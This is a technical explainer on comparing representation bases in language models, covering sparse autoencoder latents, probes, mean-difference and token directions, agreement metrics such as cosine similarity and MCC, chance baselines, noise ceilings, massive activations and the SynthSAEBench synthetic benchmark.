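# Comparing Representation Bases in Language Models: Sparse Autoencoder Latents, Token Directions and Probes

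## Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, and interpretability research tries to work out what it represents. Since an activation is a vector, the natural way to describe it is to pick some directions in its space and measure how far it extends along each. Researchers have four main ways of picking directions: using the network's own neurons, fitting directions to labelled examples, training a small network (a sparse autoencoder) to find them, or assigning one direction to each token in the vocabulary. They loosely call any such set a basis, even when it has more directions than the space has dimensions. Researchers studying the same model often reach different conclusions about which concepts are present and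 which directions matter, depending on the basis they use.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of how they work internally. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the output of every layer so far. A layer reads the stream through a linear map, performs a computation, and adds the result back through another linear map. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and these scores give the prediction of the next token.

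The inner product reads an activation h along a direction v by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. It is positive when h has a component in the direction of v, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when that component points the opposite way. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. A neuron in the next layer computes the same kind of sum before applying its nonlinearity, so the next layer can recover in a single step anything an inner product can recover from the stream.

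Nothing in the architecture makes the residual stream's coordinates special. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give the same model. In trained models, however, the coordinates are not arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. There is still no strong reason to expect one concept per coordinate, so researchers look for directions.

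### Features as directions

A feature here is a variable that the network itself represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the idea its current form, but acknowledged that "feature" is hard to define. Its preferred working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

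Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, on which all features are linear, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form is so permissive that they doubt it should be called a hypothesis. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how the researcher frames the concept. In one experiment they review, linear classifiers were trained on the activations of a small model that had learned the board game Othello. Classifiers for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my" and "your" stones reached 99%.

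An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, with the directions arranged as a pentagon.

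When directions overlap, they interfere, so a reading for one feature also picks up a share of every other feature active at that moment. If features are rarely active together, this interference is usually small and a threshold can remove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored on a single line as h = f₁ − f₂, each independently equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Taking the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ gives an error only when both features are on. This method captures a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as p shrinks, while the best linear method captures at most half. A poor score from a linear classifier therefore does not prove that a feature is missing.

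The direction a network adds when a feature is present may not be the best direction for reading that feature, which matters for almost every comparison between bases. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the representation vector and the probe vector. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". Reading "cat" along (1, 0) would also pick up "happy". The right probe is (1, −1), which gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", even though it lies at 45° to the representation vector for "cat". Linear reading requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's own two vectors can also be almost perpendicular to each other, but that they point in nearly the same direction if both have lengths close to 1.

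### Four ways to choose the directions

The architecture does make neurons special coordinates, because it applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. In a transformer, neurons are in the MLP layers, which alternate with attention, and each has input weights that read from the residual stream and output weights that write to it. They are learned by training the model to predict text, without any interpretability objective. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is only one cause of this. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with a different neuron, rotating both features by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

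Examples labelled as having or lacking a concept can give a direction in two ways. One is to train a probe, a classifier that is usually linear. Training picks the weights that best separate the two groups, including weights whose only use is to cancel interference. The other is to take the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. This estimates how the concept shifts the activation. Both are lists of n numbers, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that they are different kinds of object. For example, suppose a probe and a mean difference both equal (1, 1). Doubling the scale of the first coordinate, which only changes its unit of measurement, turns the mean difference into (2, 1), but the probe must become (½, 1) to keep giving the same readings. Their cosine similarity drops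 from 1 to 0.8.

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights, so it can use only k neurons, or k units of some other basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used such probes to trace concepts to a few neurons. It shortlisted the neurons whose mean activation differed most between examples with and without the concept, then refit the probe on fewer and fewer of them. Concept detectors are often scored by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

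A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network whose job is to rebuild activations from a few active units, or latents, out of a very large pool. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, latent i has an encoder direction uᵢ, which sets when it fires, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds back:

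fᵢ(h) = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b₀ + f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the b terms are learned constants. Training minimises the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes total latent activity, with weight λ, and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. It includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the decoder vectors. The decoder directions together form a dictionary, a large set of directions from which each model activation is reconstructed as a sparse sum. The objective does not reward a latent for matching a human concept or for affecting the model's output.

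An SAE has to balance sparsity against reconstruction accuracy. L0, the average number of latents active on a token, measures sparsity. Explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, measures accuracy. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and all three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens.

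Other SAEs replace the ReLU with a higher threshold (JumpReLU) or keep only the k largest values (TopK). *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that all three encoders amount to one step of a classical sparse-coding algorithm, each with a different penalty, and that none allows negative values. As a result, a two-way concept such as male versus female tends to split into two latents or lose one of its sides, whereas a mean difference represents both sides on one axis with opposite signs. Some mismatch between SAEs and supervised directions therefore comes from the encoder's design.

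Each token direction corresponds to one token in the vocabulary, so a concept with no single-token name has no direction of its own. The simplest token direction is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, whose inner product with the final residual stream gives that token's score (leaving aside a normalisation step). For earlier layers, researchers use a lens, a method that turns an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary. For instance, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* derives each token's direction from the average effect that a small change in the activation has on the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later. Token directions are defined by their relation to the model's output, rather than by how well they reconstruct activations or separate labelled groups.

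Researchers can also use a direction from any source to intervene on the model. Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v. The length of v affects steering but not ablation, so the two interventions do not test quite the same thing even when they use the same vector.

### One vector, several descriptions

With n independent directions in n dimensions, every vector has exactly one set of coordinates. SAE dictionaries and token directions are normally overcomplete, meaning they have more directions than dimensions, so the same vector can have many sets of coordinates. For example, with the unit-length directions e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and g = (e₁ + e₂)/√2, the activation (1, 1) can be written as either e₁ + e₂ or √2 g.

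The activation's inner products with the three directions are 1, 1 and 1.41. Someone who reads by inner product will report that all three are present, g most strongly. But the activation equals both e₁ + e₂ and 1.41 g, so it can be written without g or with g alone. Any weighted average of these two decompositions also works. Multiplying each direction by its inner product and adding the results gives (2, 2), twice the original activation, because this counts the overlaps more than once.

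The vectors e₁ + e₂ and 1.41 g are equal, but their coefficients sum to 2 and 1.41 respectively, so an SAE-style sparsity penalty favours g alone. Suppose e₁ stands for French, e₂ for legal language and g for French legal text. An analyst who reads the activation by inner products finds French in it, while one who applies the sparsity penalty finds only French legal text, even though both use the same dictionary on the same vector. Such differences also arise with real token directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a sparse decomposition yields a different, and typically less redundant, list of concepts than the top inner products do. An SAE's encoder is a third rule, since one linear pass and a threshold only approximate the sparsest solution.

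Sometimes different sets of active features produce the same activation, so no rule can distinguish them. Shi and colleagues give the example of three feature directions in a plane, at 120° to one another. If one feature is active, a thresholded reading recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when no features are active.

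### Features and latents

Much of the SAE literature, including Templeton and colleagues, calls the units of an SAE "features". This obscures that a latent is an estimate of something in the network, and the estimate may be wrong.

Heimersheim (2024), in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, objects to SAE latents that exist only because a concept is common in the data. He does not mind an SAE that misses a feature because its data lacked the concept. In one of his examples, a model is trained without Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on that model's activations over text that includes it. The SAE may well find a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax because this helps compress the data, even though the model has no dedicated direction for it. In his other example, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games finds a latent that looks like "strategic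 deception". The model has no such variable. It represents something like "power dynamics", and the deceptive moves in those games happened to cluster. A monitor built on the latent would then miss deception that arose from the same variable in another setting.

Both cases are hypothetical, and Heimersheim says he is worried but not confident. Either way, the SAE loss above has no term for what later layers do with an activation, so good reconstruction cannot show that the latents are the variables the network itself uses. He proposes a test that mixes five real latents with five made-up directions of similar properties, to see whether anyone can pick out the real ones from the model's behaviour without access to the dataset.

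### What bases can disagree about

Two bases may differ in geometry, detection, causal effect or verbal description. They differ in geometry if a direction in one is not close to any direction in the other. They differ in detection if they identify a concept in different inputs, and in causal effect if steering or ablating along them changes the model's behaviour in different ways. Verbal descriptions are the labels that people or models attach to a direction, usually after looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes.

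Any combination of these can hold without the rest. In the "cat" example above, two vectors 45° apart belong to one feature, so a geometric difference need not mean a difference in content. Shi and colleagues likewise distinguish three claims that each need their own evidence: that a feature's value can be decoded, that its direction has been found, and that the network uses it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, describes two latents that looked alike but had different causal effects. They came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of MLP layers. Both fired on the word "green", had similar top examples and promoted similar green-related tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The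 second latent fed into later latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and when they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

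## Measuring whether two sets of directions agree

Comparing two sets of directions usually starts with their geometry, which requires no text and no running model. The next steps are to compare their activations over a corpus, then to test whether several directions from one set can together replace a single direction from the other. Each measure misses something. Each also gives non-zero scores to unrelated directions, so a score is informative only when compared with the score expected by chance.

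### Cosine and best match

The basic measure for two directions v and w is the cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

For a concept with two poles, such as male versus female, the sign of the cosine similarity depends only on which pole the researcher listed first, so many comparisons use the absolute value. The sign matters more for SAE latents, which can add their decoder direction but not subtract it.

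A latent also has two directions, an encoder direction and a decoder direction. It is natural to compare the decoder direction with a mean difference and the encoder direction with a probe. A probe and a decoder direction can have a low cosine even when both belong to the same feature, as in the earlier "cat" example.

To look for a direction v in a whole dictionary, researchers take its best match:

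c(v) = max over j of cos(v, dⱼ)

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) counts a latent as shared between two SAEs if its best match in the other SAE has a cosine of at least 0.7. This cut-off is a convention and fairly loose, since at 0.7 only about half (0.49) of a direction's squared length lies along its match. Several latents can also have the same best match, so ten near-copies of one direction in a dictionary can count as ten shared latents even if the other SAE has only one latent that matches them.

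### One-to-one matching and MCC

One-to-one matching removes that double counting. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of two dictionaries A and B as

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over M of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

Here n is the size of the smaller dictionary, M is any pairing of each of its n directions with a different direction in the other, and the sum runs over the pairs in M. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one. Song and colleagues call the result pairwise MCC when both dictionaries come from training, and ground-truth MCC when one of them holds the known true features of an artificial dataset.

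The Hungarian algorithm can pair directions differently from best matching. Suppose latents a₁ and a₂ point at 0° and 55° in a plane, and directions b₁ and b₂ point at 25° and −35°. Both latents are closest to b₁, with cosines of 0.91 and 0.87, so the average best match is 0.89. Pairing a₁ with b₁ would leave a₂ with b₂, which is perpendicular to it. The Hungarian algorithm therefore pairs a₁ with b₂ (0.82) and a₂ with b₁ (0.87), for an MCC of 0.84. This maximizes the total but separates a₁ from its closest match, so the individual pairs in an MCC can mislead even when the average is sound.

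MCC also ignores directions in the larger set that are left unpaired. If an SAE has 4,096 latents and the data contain 16,384 features, the average covers 4,096 pairs, and the other 12,288 features don't affect the score. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports uniqueness alongside MCC. Uniqueness is the number of different features that are some latent's best match, divided by the number of latents. In the earlier two-latent example, it would be 0.5, because both latents have b₁ as their best match.

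MCC refers to more than one quantity. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to 2016 work on recovering hidden source signals, where it was an average correlation between variables. Song and colleagues instead average cosines between directions. A high value on one does not guarantee a high value on the other.

### Correlation of activations

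The correlation version runs both sets over the same text. If f and g are the activations of two latents on each token, with means f̄ and ḡ, their Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (f − f̄)(g − ḡ) / √( Σ (f − f̄)² · Σ (g − ḡ)² )

with every sum taken over tokens. A probe's score or a 0/1 label can take the place of either latent, which makes this measure usable where there is no second dictionary.

Two sets of latents can have similar directions but different activations, or similar activations but different directions. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, score directions and activations separately under the same Hungarian matching. In one test on artificial data, an SAE recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.98, but its latents' activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Keeping the dictionary fixed and solving for the best activations on each input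 raised the correlation to 0.975, so most of the error in the activations came from the encoder.

Conversely, two latents can fire on the same tokens but write different directions. Let v and u be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the decoder directions be (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2. If the activation is always a multiple of v, an SAE can reconstruct it by firing both latents equally, because the u components cancel. The latents' activations then correlate perfectly, while their decoder directions have a cosine of zero. A researcher who looks only at top-activating texts would call the latents duplicates, but deleting one leaves an unwanted u component in the activation.

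Correlation also rises when the concepts themselves occur together. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues built artificial encoders whose outputs mixed several variables. When those variables were strongly correlated in the data, MCC reached 0.97 even though no output isolated a single variable. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reduces this risk by choosing the best latent for each concept on one dataset and measuring its correlation with that concept on another, where the concepts vary independently. However, its "MCC" does not use one-to-one matching, so the same latent can be chosen for several concepts.

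Correlation can also be low when the information is present. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a voltage equals √(a₁² + a₂²), and the encoder stores a₁ and a₂ separately. Together they determine the voltage exactly, but neither predicts it alone. A regression on all the outputs catches some of these cases, but it also gives a perfect score to any invertible linear mixture of the true variables, so a good fit doesn't show that an individual latent matches an individual variable.

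### Rebuilding one direction from several

A concept may have no single match in a dictionary because the dictionary divides it among several latents. To test for this, the researcher can ask how much of the direction k dictionary elements capture. Matching pursuit, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe as the encoder of one type of SAE, gives a simple procedure. Start with the remainder r₀ = v. At each step, find the unit-length element d with the largest inner product with the remainder, and subtract its contribution:

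rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − (d · rₜ) d

After k steps, the captured share is

share = 1 − ‖rₖ‖² / ‖v‖²

For k = 1, this share is the square of the best-match cosine. If v is the sum of two perpendicular latents of equal weight, its best-match cosine is 0.71, and the share is 0.5 with one element and 1 with two. Plotting the share against k therefore shows whether a direction is missing or has been split across several elements. For a two-way concept, it makes sense to search by absolute cosine and allow negative coefficients, though an SAE could not use them.

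The measure becomes uninformative as k grows, because 2,304 linearly independent elements can reconstruct any direction in 2,304 dimensions. It also does not show whether the chosen latents are ever active together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs improved their reconstructions by using accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. A search for k elements can use the same overlaps.

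### What chance produces

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. According to *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010), the deviation of a random angle from 90° in n dimensions, measured in radians and multiplied by √n, approaches a standard normal distribution as n grows. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For Gemma-2-2B, which has a width of 2,304 dimensions, this is 1/48, or about 0.021. If a researcher picks two directions in advance and finds a cosine of 0.10, that cosine is almost five standard deviations from zero.

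Searching a dictionary changes the calculation, because the search keeps only the largest value. The extreme angles among many random vectors follow their own laws, which *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) works out. A handy approximation for the best of N random directions is

√(2 ln N / n)

For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions this gives 0.098, and the average is slightly lower, at about 0.09. A cosine of 0.10, though striking for a single pair, is therefore expected for the best match in a search through unrelated directions. This level rises slowly with dictionary size, reaching only 0.12 for 34 million directions, but it rises faster as the number of dimensions falls. In *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, each feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

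Chance agreement rises further when several elements are used together. Ten elements chosen from 65,536 random ones capture roughly 7% of a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, against less than 1% for the best single element. Chance agreement can also be high between whole groups of directions. Delisle and Tan compared the spaces spanned by groups of latents from separately trained SAEs, scoring each pair of spaces by the average squared cosine of the angles between them. The score was 0.68 for 455 latents in GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, but random groups of that size would score 0.59. For 141 latents in Qwen-2.5-7B, the score was only 0.36, but random groups would score 0.04, so the lower score is much stronger evidence of agreement.

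Chance correlations depend on the number of samples, much as chance cosines depend on the number of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues show that when the best match to a variable is chosen from m random outputs over n samples, the correlation expected by chance is about √(2 ln m / n). With 65,536 outputs, that is 0.15 for 1,000 samples and 0.015 for 100,000. Real latents fire rarely, which makes chance correlations larger than this formula suggests. If a concept appears on two tokens in a sample of 1,000 and a latent also fires on two, a single shared token gives a correlation of 0.5. Among 65,536 latents firing that rarely at random, about 260 would share at least one token with the concept.

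The cosine levels above assume that every direction in the space is equally likely, which isn't true of directions taken from real activations. If a researcher splits tokens into two groups at random, the difference between the group means reflects no concept, but it mostly points where activations vary most. A second random split gives a vector that leans the same way or the opposite way. In 2,304 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two such vectors is 0.021 if variance is spread evenly, about 0.34 if one direction holds half the variance and the rest is spread evenly, and about 0.81 if that direction holds 97%, as it does in the middle of GPT-2.

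Meaningful directions also tend to be more similar to each other than random directions are. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed mean-difference vectors for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety and alignment. In Qwen3-8B, the set had only 10.3 effective dimensions by a standard measure, which implies a typical cosine of 1/√10.3, or 0.31, between two of the vectors. Part of that similarity comes from shared meaning, since the largest shared direction separates good conduct from bad. Still, a cosine of 0.3 is ordinary for two vectors in this set, whereas for random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions it would be about 19 standard deviations from the mean. A better baseline than random directions uses the same activations and fitting method with shuffled labels, and repeats the whole search for a best match.

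### Noise in the estimated directions

A low cosine can also come from noise, because every fitted direction depends on the examples used to fit it. One can check for this by splitting the examples in half, estimating the direction on each half, and taking the cosine between the two estimates. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits its patients into two groups this way and compares the similarity of its false-negative and false-positive directions with the agreement between halves. This baseline is needed because sampling error keeps the cosine below 1 even between two estimates of the same direction.

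The reasoning is short. Write an estimate as v + e, where v is the true direction and e is noise. In many dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to v and to each other. The cosine between two half-data estimates is then close to

ρ = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + ‖e‖²)

and the cosine between estimates from two different methods is close to

observed cosine = true cosine × √(ρ₁ ρ₂)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the same relation for correlations. If the halves agree at 0.90 for one method and 0.80 for the other, half-data estimates from the two methods can agree at no more than √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.85, even if both methods estimate exactly the same direction. Using the full data doubles the sample and halves the noise term ‖e‖², which raises each reliability from ρ to 2ρ/(1 + ρ) (the Spearman–Brown formula). The two reliabilities become 0.95 and 0.89, and the ceiling rises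 to 0.92. An observed cosine of 0.85 between full-data vectors would be slightly below this ceiling, so something other than noise would have to explain the gap.

The ceiling assumes that the two methods' errors are independent. A probe and a mean difference fitted to the same examples share some of their errors, which can push their cosine above the ceiling. Fitting the probe on one half of the examples and the mean difference on the other half avoids this. Dividing the observed cosine by the ceiling estimates the true cosine, but only when the reliabilities are reasonably high. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports that in simulations with reliabilities of 0.2, 50 units and three measurements of each, the product of the two estimated reliabilities was often zero or negative, so there was no usable ceiling to divide by.

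Scherbakov and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on concept vectors. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each of 1,036 concepts and another 1,000 for its named opposite, across five languages and ten genres. They split the stories into halves of 500 per side and computed the mean difference in each half. The two results had a median cosine of 0.994–0.995 in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, so noise in these vectors would not explain a low cosine with another direction.

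With 8 stories per side, agreement between the halves was 0.39–0.47, even though the vectors already separated unseen stories with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93. At 128 stories, agreement was 0.91–0.93. These figures fit the noise model well. For k times as much data, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts an agreement of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which gives 0.91–0.93 for the 8-story figures with k = 16. A vector can therefore classify well even when its direction is poorly determined, so a good detection score is not enough to justify a geometric comparison. Agreement rose most slowly for concepts whose two sides use similar words, such as egoism versus altruism.

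Comparing vectors from two halves of the data cannot detect an error that both halves share. Two language models each wrote half of the stories, and vectors built from one model's stories had a median cosine of about 0.87 with vectors built from the other's. This is far below the 0.994 between halves at the same sample size, so the difference comes from which model wrote the stories. Detection was only slightly worse across models, with vectors from one model's stories classifying the other's at a median AUROC of 0.993–0.998.

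### Mismatched activations

Two methods can also seem to disagree because they were applied to different activations. The layer is the most obvious setting to check, since a dictionary for one layer describes that layer's activations, and later layers add to them. The spread of variance across directions also changes between layers, so a cosine that is well above chance at one layer may not be at another. In the small model Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, held 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 93% at layer 4 and 45% at layer 10.

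Token position can matter just as much. The beginning of a text often has activations many times larger than the rest, and some models add a special start token that behaves in the same way. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance with and without these tokens, refitting PC1 each time:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
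| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token is enough for GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing for Qwen. If Llama is run without its start token, PC1 still holds 91% of the variance after the first position is dropped. Scherbakov and colleagues skip the first 50 tokens of every story, so comparing their vectors with a dictionary trained on all positions would mix two quite different populations of activations.

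Whitening activations rescales every principal component to have similar variance, which changes the angles between directions. A researcher therefore has to convert whitened directions back before comparing them with directions from raw activations. Normalising each activation by dividing it by its length doesn't change its direction. Encoder and decoder directions need different conversions after whitening, for the same reason that rescaling a coordinate, as described earlier, changes a probe and a mean difference in opposite ways.

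Two methods may use texts that differ in subject matter or just in formatting, and even a difference in formatting can look like a systematic disagreement between the methods. In Qwen3-8B, vectors computed from stories placed directly in the context had an average cosine of 0.92 with vectors computed from the same stories placed after a request that named the concept and its opposite. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the shift across all 1,036 concepts, and concepts about style, such as verbosity, moved more than emotional ones, such as comforting versus tormenting.

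Even passage length can change a dictionary's apparent quality. Delisle and Tan tested one published SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of 128, 512 and about 2,000 tokens. Its explained variance fell from 97.6% to 93.7% and then 88.1%, because PC1, which the SAE reconstructs easily, accounted for less of the variance. Opening tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages. Outside PC1, the unexplained share fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%. Fitting and scoring every direction on the same stored activations removes most of these mismatches.

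### Massive activations

The first principal component (PC1) holds most of the variance because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early MLP layers write these values, which make attention heads attend to those tokens largely regardless of content. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models, mostly at the middle layer, where PC1 usually held 70–99.9% of the variance. They measured each latent's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

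The cause is the kind of cancellation described above for two latents that fire together. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can rebuild a multiple of v with the decoder directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

by firing both equally. Another run can use a different u, or a different angle θ, and do just as well. At θ = 80°, latents from two such runs can have cosines of only 0.03 with each other while both runs rebuild v perfectly. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its working latents, and at most 2.6% of a model's tiles had a match in another run.

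Tiles look important for the same reason. Deleting one of the two latents at θ = 80° leaves its partner's u component uncancelled, so the squared error is 8.3 times the squared size of the original signal, whereas deleting both gives a squared error equal to the signal's squared size. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each top latent that lay outside PC1 reproduced 97% of the damage from removing the latents completely, which supports this explanation.

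TopK SAEs are vulnerable because they limit how many latents fire but not how strongly. Two tiles, each at 80° to v, need a combined activation 5.8 times as large as a single latent pointing along v, so a penalty on activation size favours the single latent. Adding this penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. In every model tested, SAEs with a plain ReLU and this penalty, like those in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had matches for 95–100% of their top-50 latents.

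Massive activations also inflate explained variance. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained variance divides into

total = w × (unexplained share of PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the unexplained fraction of the total variance is roughly 1 − w times the unexplained fraction outside PC1, where w is PC1's share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

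The proposed fix, called bypass, trains the SAE without PC1. After subtracting the average from each activation, the researcher removes the component along v, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back to the output so that the language model still receives it. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models. Agreement across the whole dictionary barely changed in most models, so bypass mainly corrects which latents look important and does not fix the general instability of SAEs.

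Researchers with an existing SAE can get most of the benefit without retraining it. Excluding every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01 removed no more than 4% of the latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had matches. These latents were also more useful for changing behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, editing five latents switched a verb between "is" and "are" 32% of the time, up from 0% before the exclusion.

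Probing scores, by contrast, barely changed with bypass. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents for four tasks involving sentiment, news topics and emotions. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy with bypass differed from the standard SAE's by less than one percentage point in every model, and differences on single tasks ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points. PC1 is of little use to such classifiers. Alone, it gave about 38–40% accuracy, and removing it from the full activation changed a probe's accuracy by less than 0.2 points. An SAE can therefore score normally on concept detection even when its most important latents and its explained variance mostly reflect a few enormous activations.

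## Testing dictionaries on synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so agreement between two dictionaries cannot show that either one is correct. Researchers therefore also train SAEs on artificial activations, which they build from features of their own choosing. They first pick N unit-length directions dᵢ in n dimensions. For each activation, a random draw decides which few features are present and how strongly, which gives the coefficients cᵢ. The activation is the sum

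h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N

The SAE trains on these activations alone and never receives the directions or the coefficients. Afterwards the researcher compares its latents with both.

Direction recovery measures how close the decoder directions come to the true ones. Some papers report ground-truth MCC, and others report the share of true features that have a latent whose decoder direction exceeds some cosine similarity with them, such as 0.95. Firing recovery treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

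How hard the task is depends heavily on interference. Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and all feature directions are random in n dimensions. The inner product with an absent feature's direction should be zero, but it is a sum of k small overlaps, with a standard deviation of about √(k/n). With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, this is 0.21, so an active feature's inner product of about 1 stands out clearly. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, it is 0.45. If there are 3,200 features in all, about 40 absent features will then have inner products above 1, but only about half of the 20 active ones will.

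### SynthSAEBench

Many earlier synthetic tests used fewer than ten independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be larger and more realistic. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Firing rates range from 40% down to 0.05% and follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few features are common and most are rare.

About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. For example, "golden retriever" requires "dog", and "dog" excludes "bird". A child's strength also scales with its parent's. To add further correlations, the generator draws a Gaussian number for each feature, some of them correlated, and switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. A feature's threshold sets how often it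 fires.

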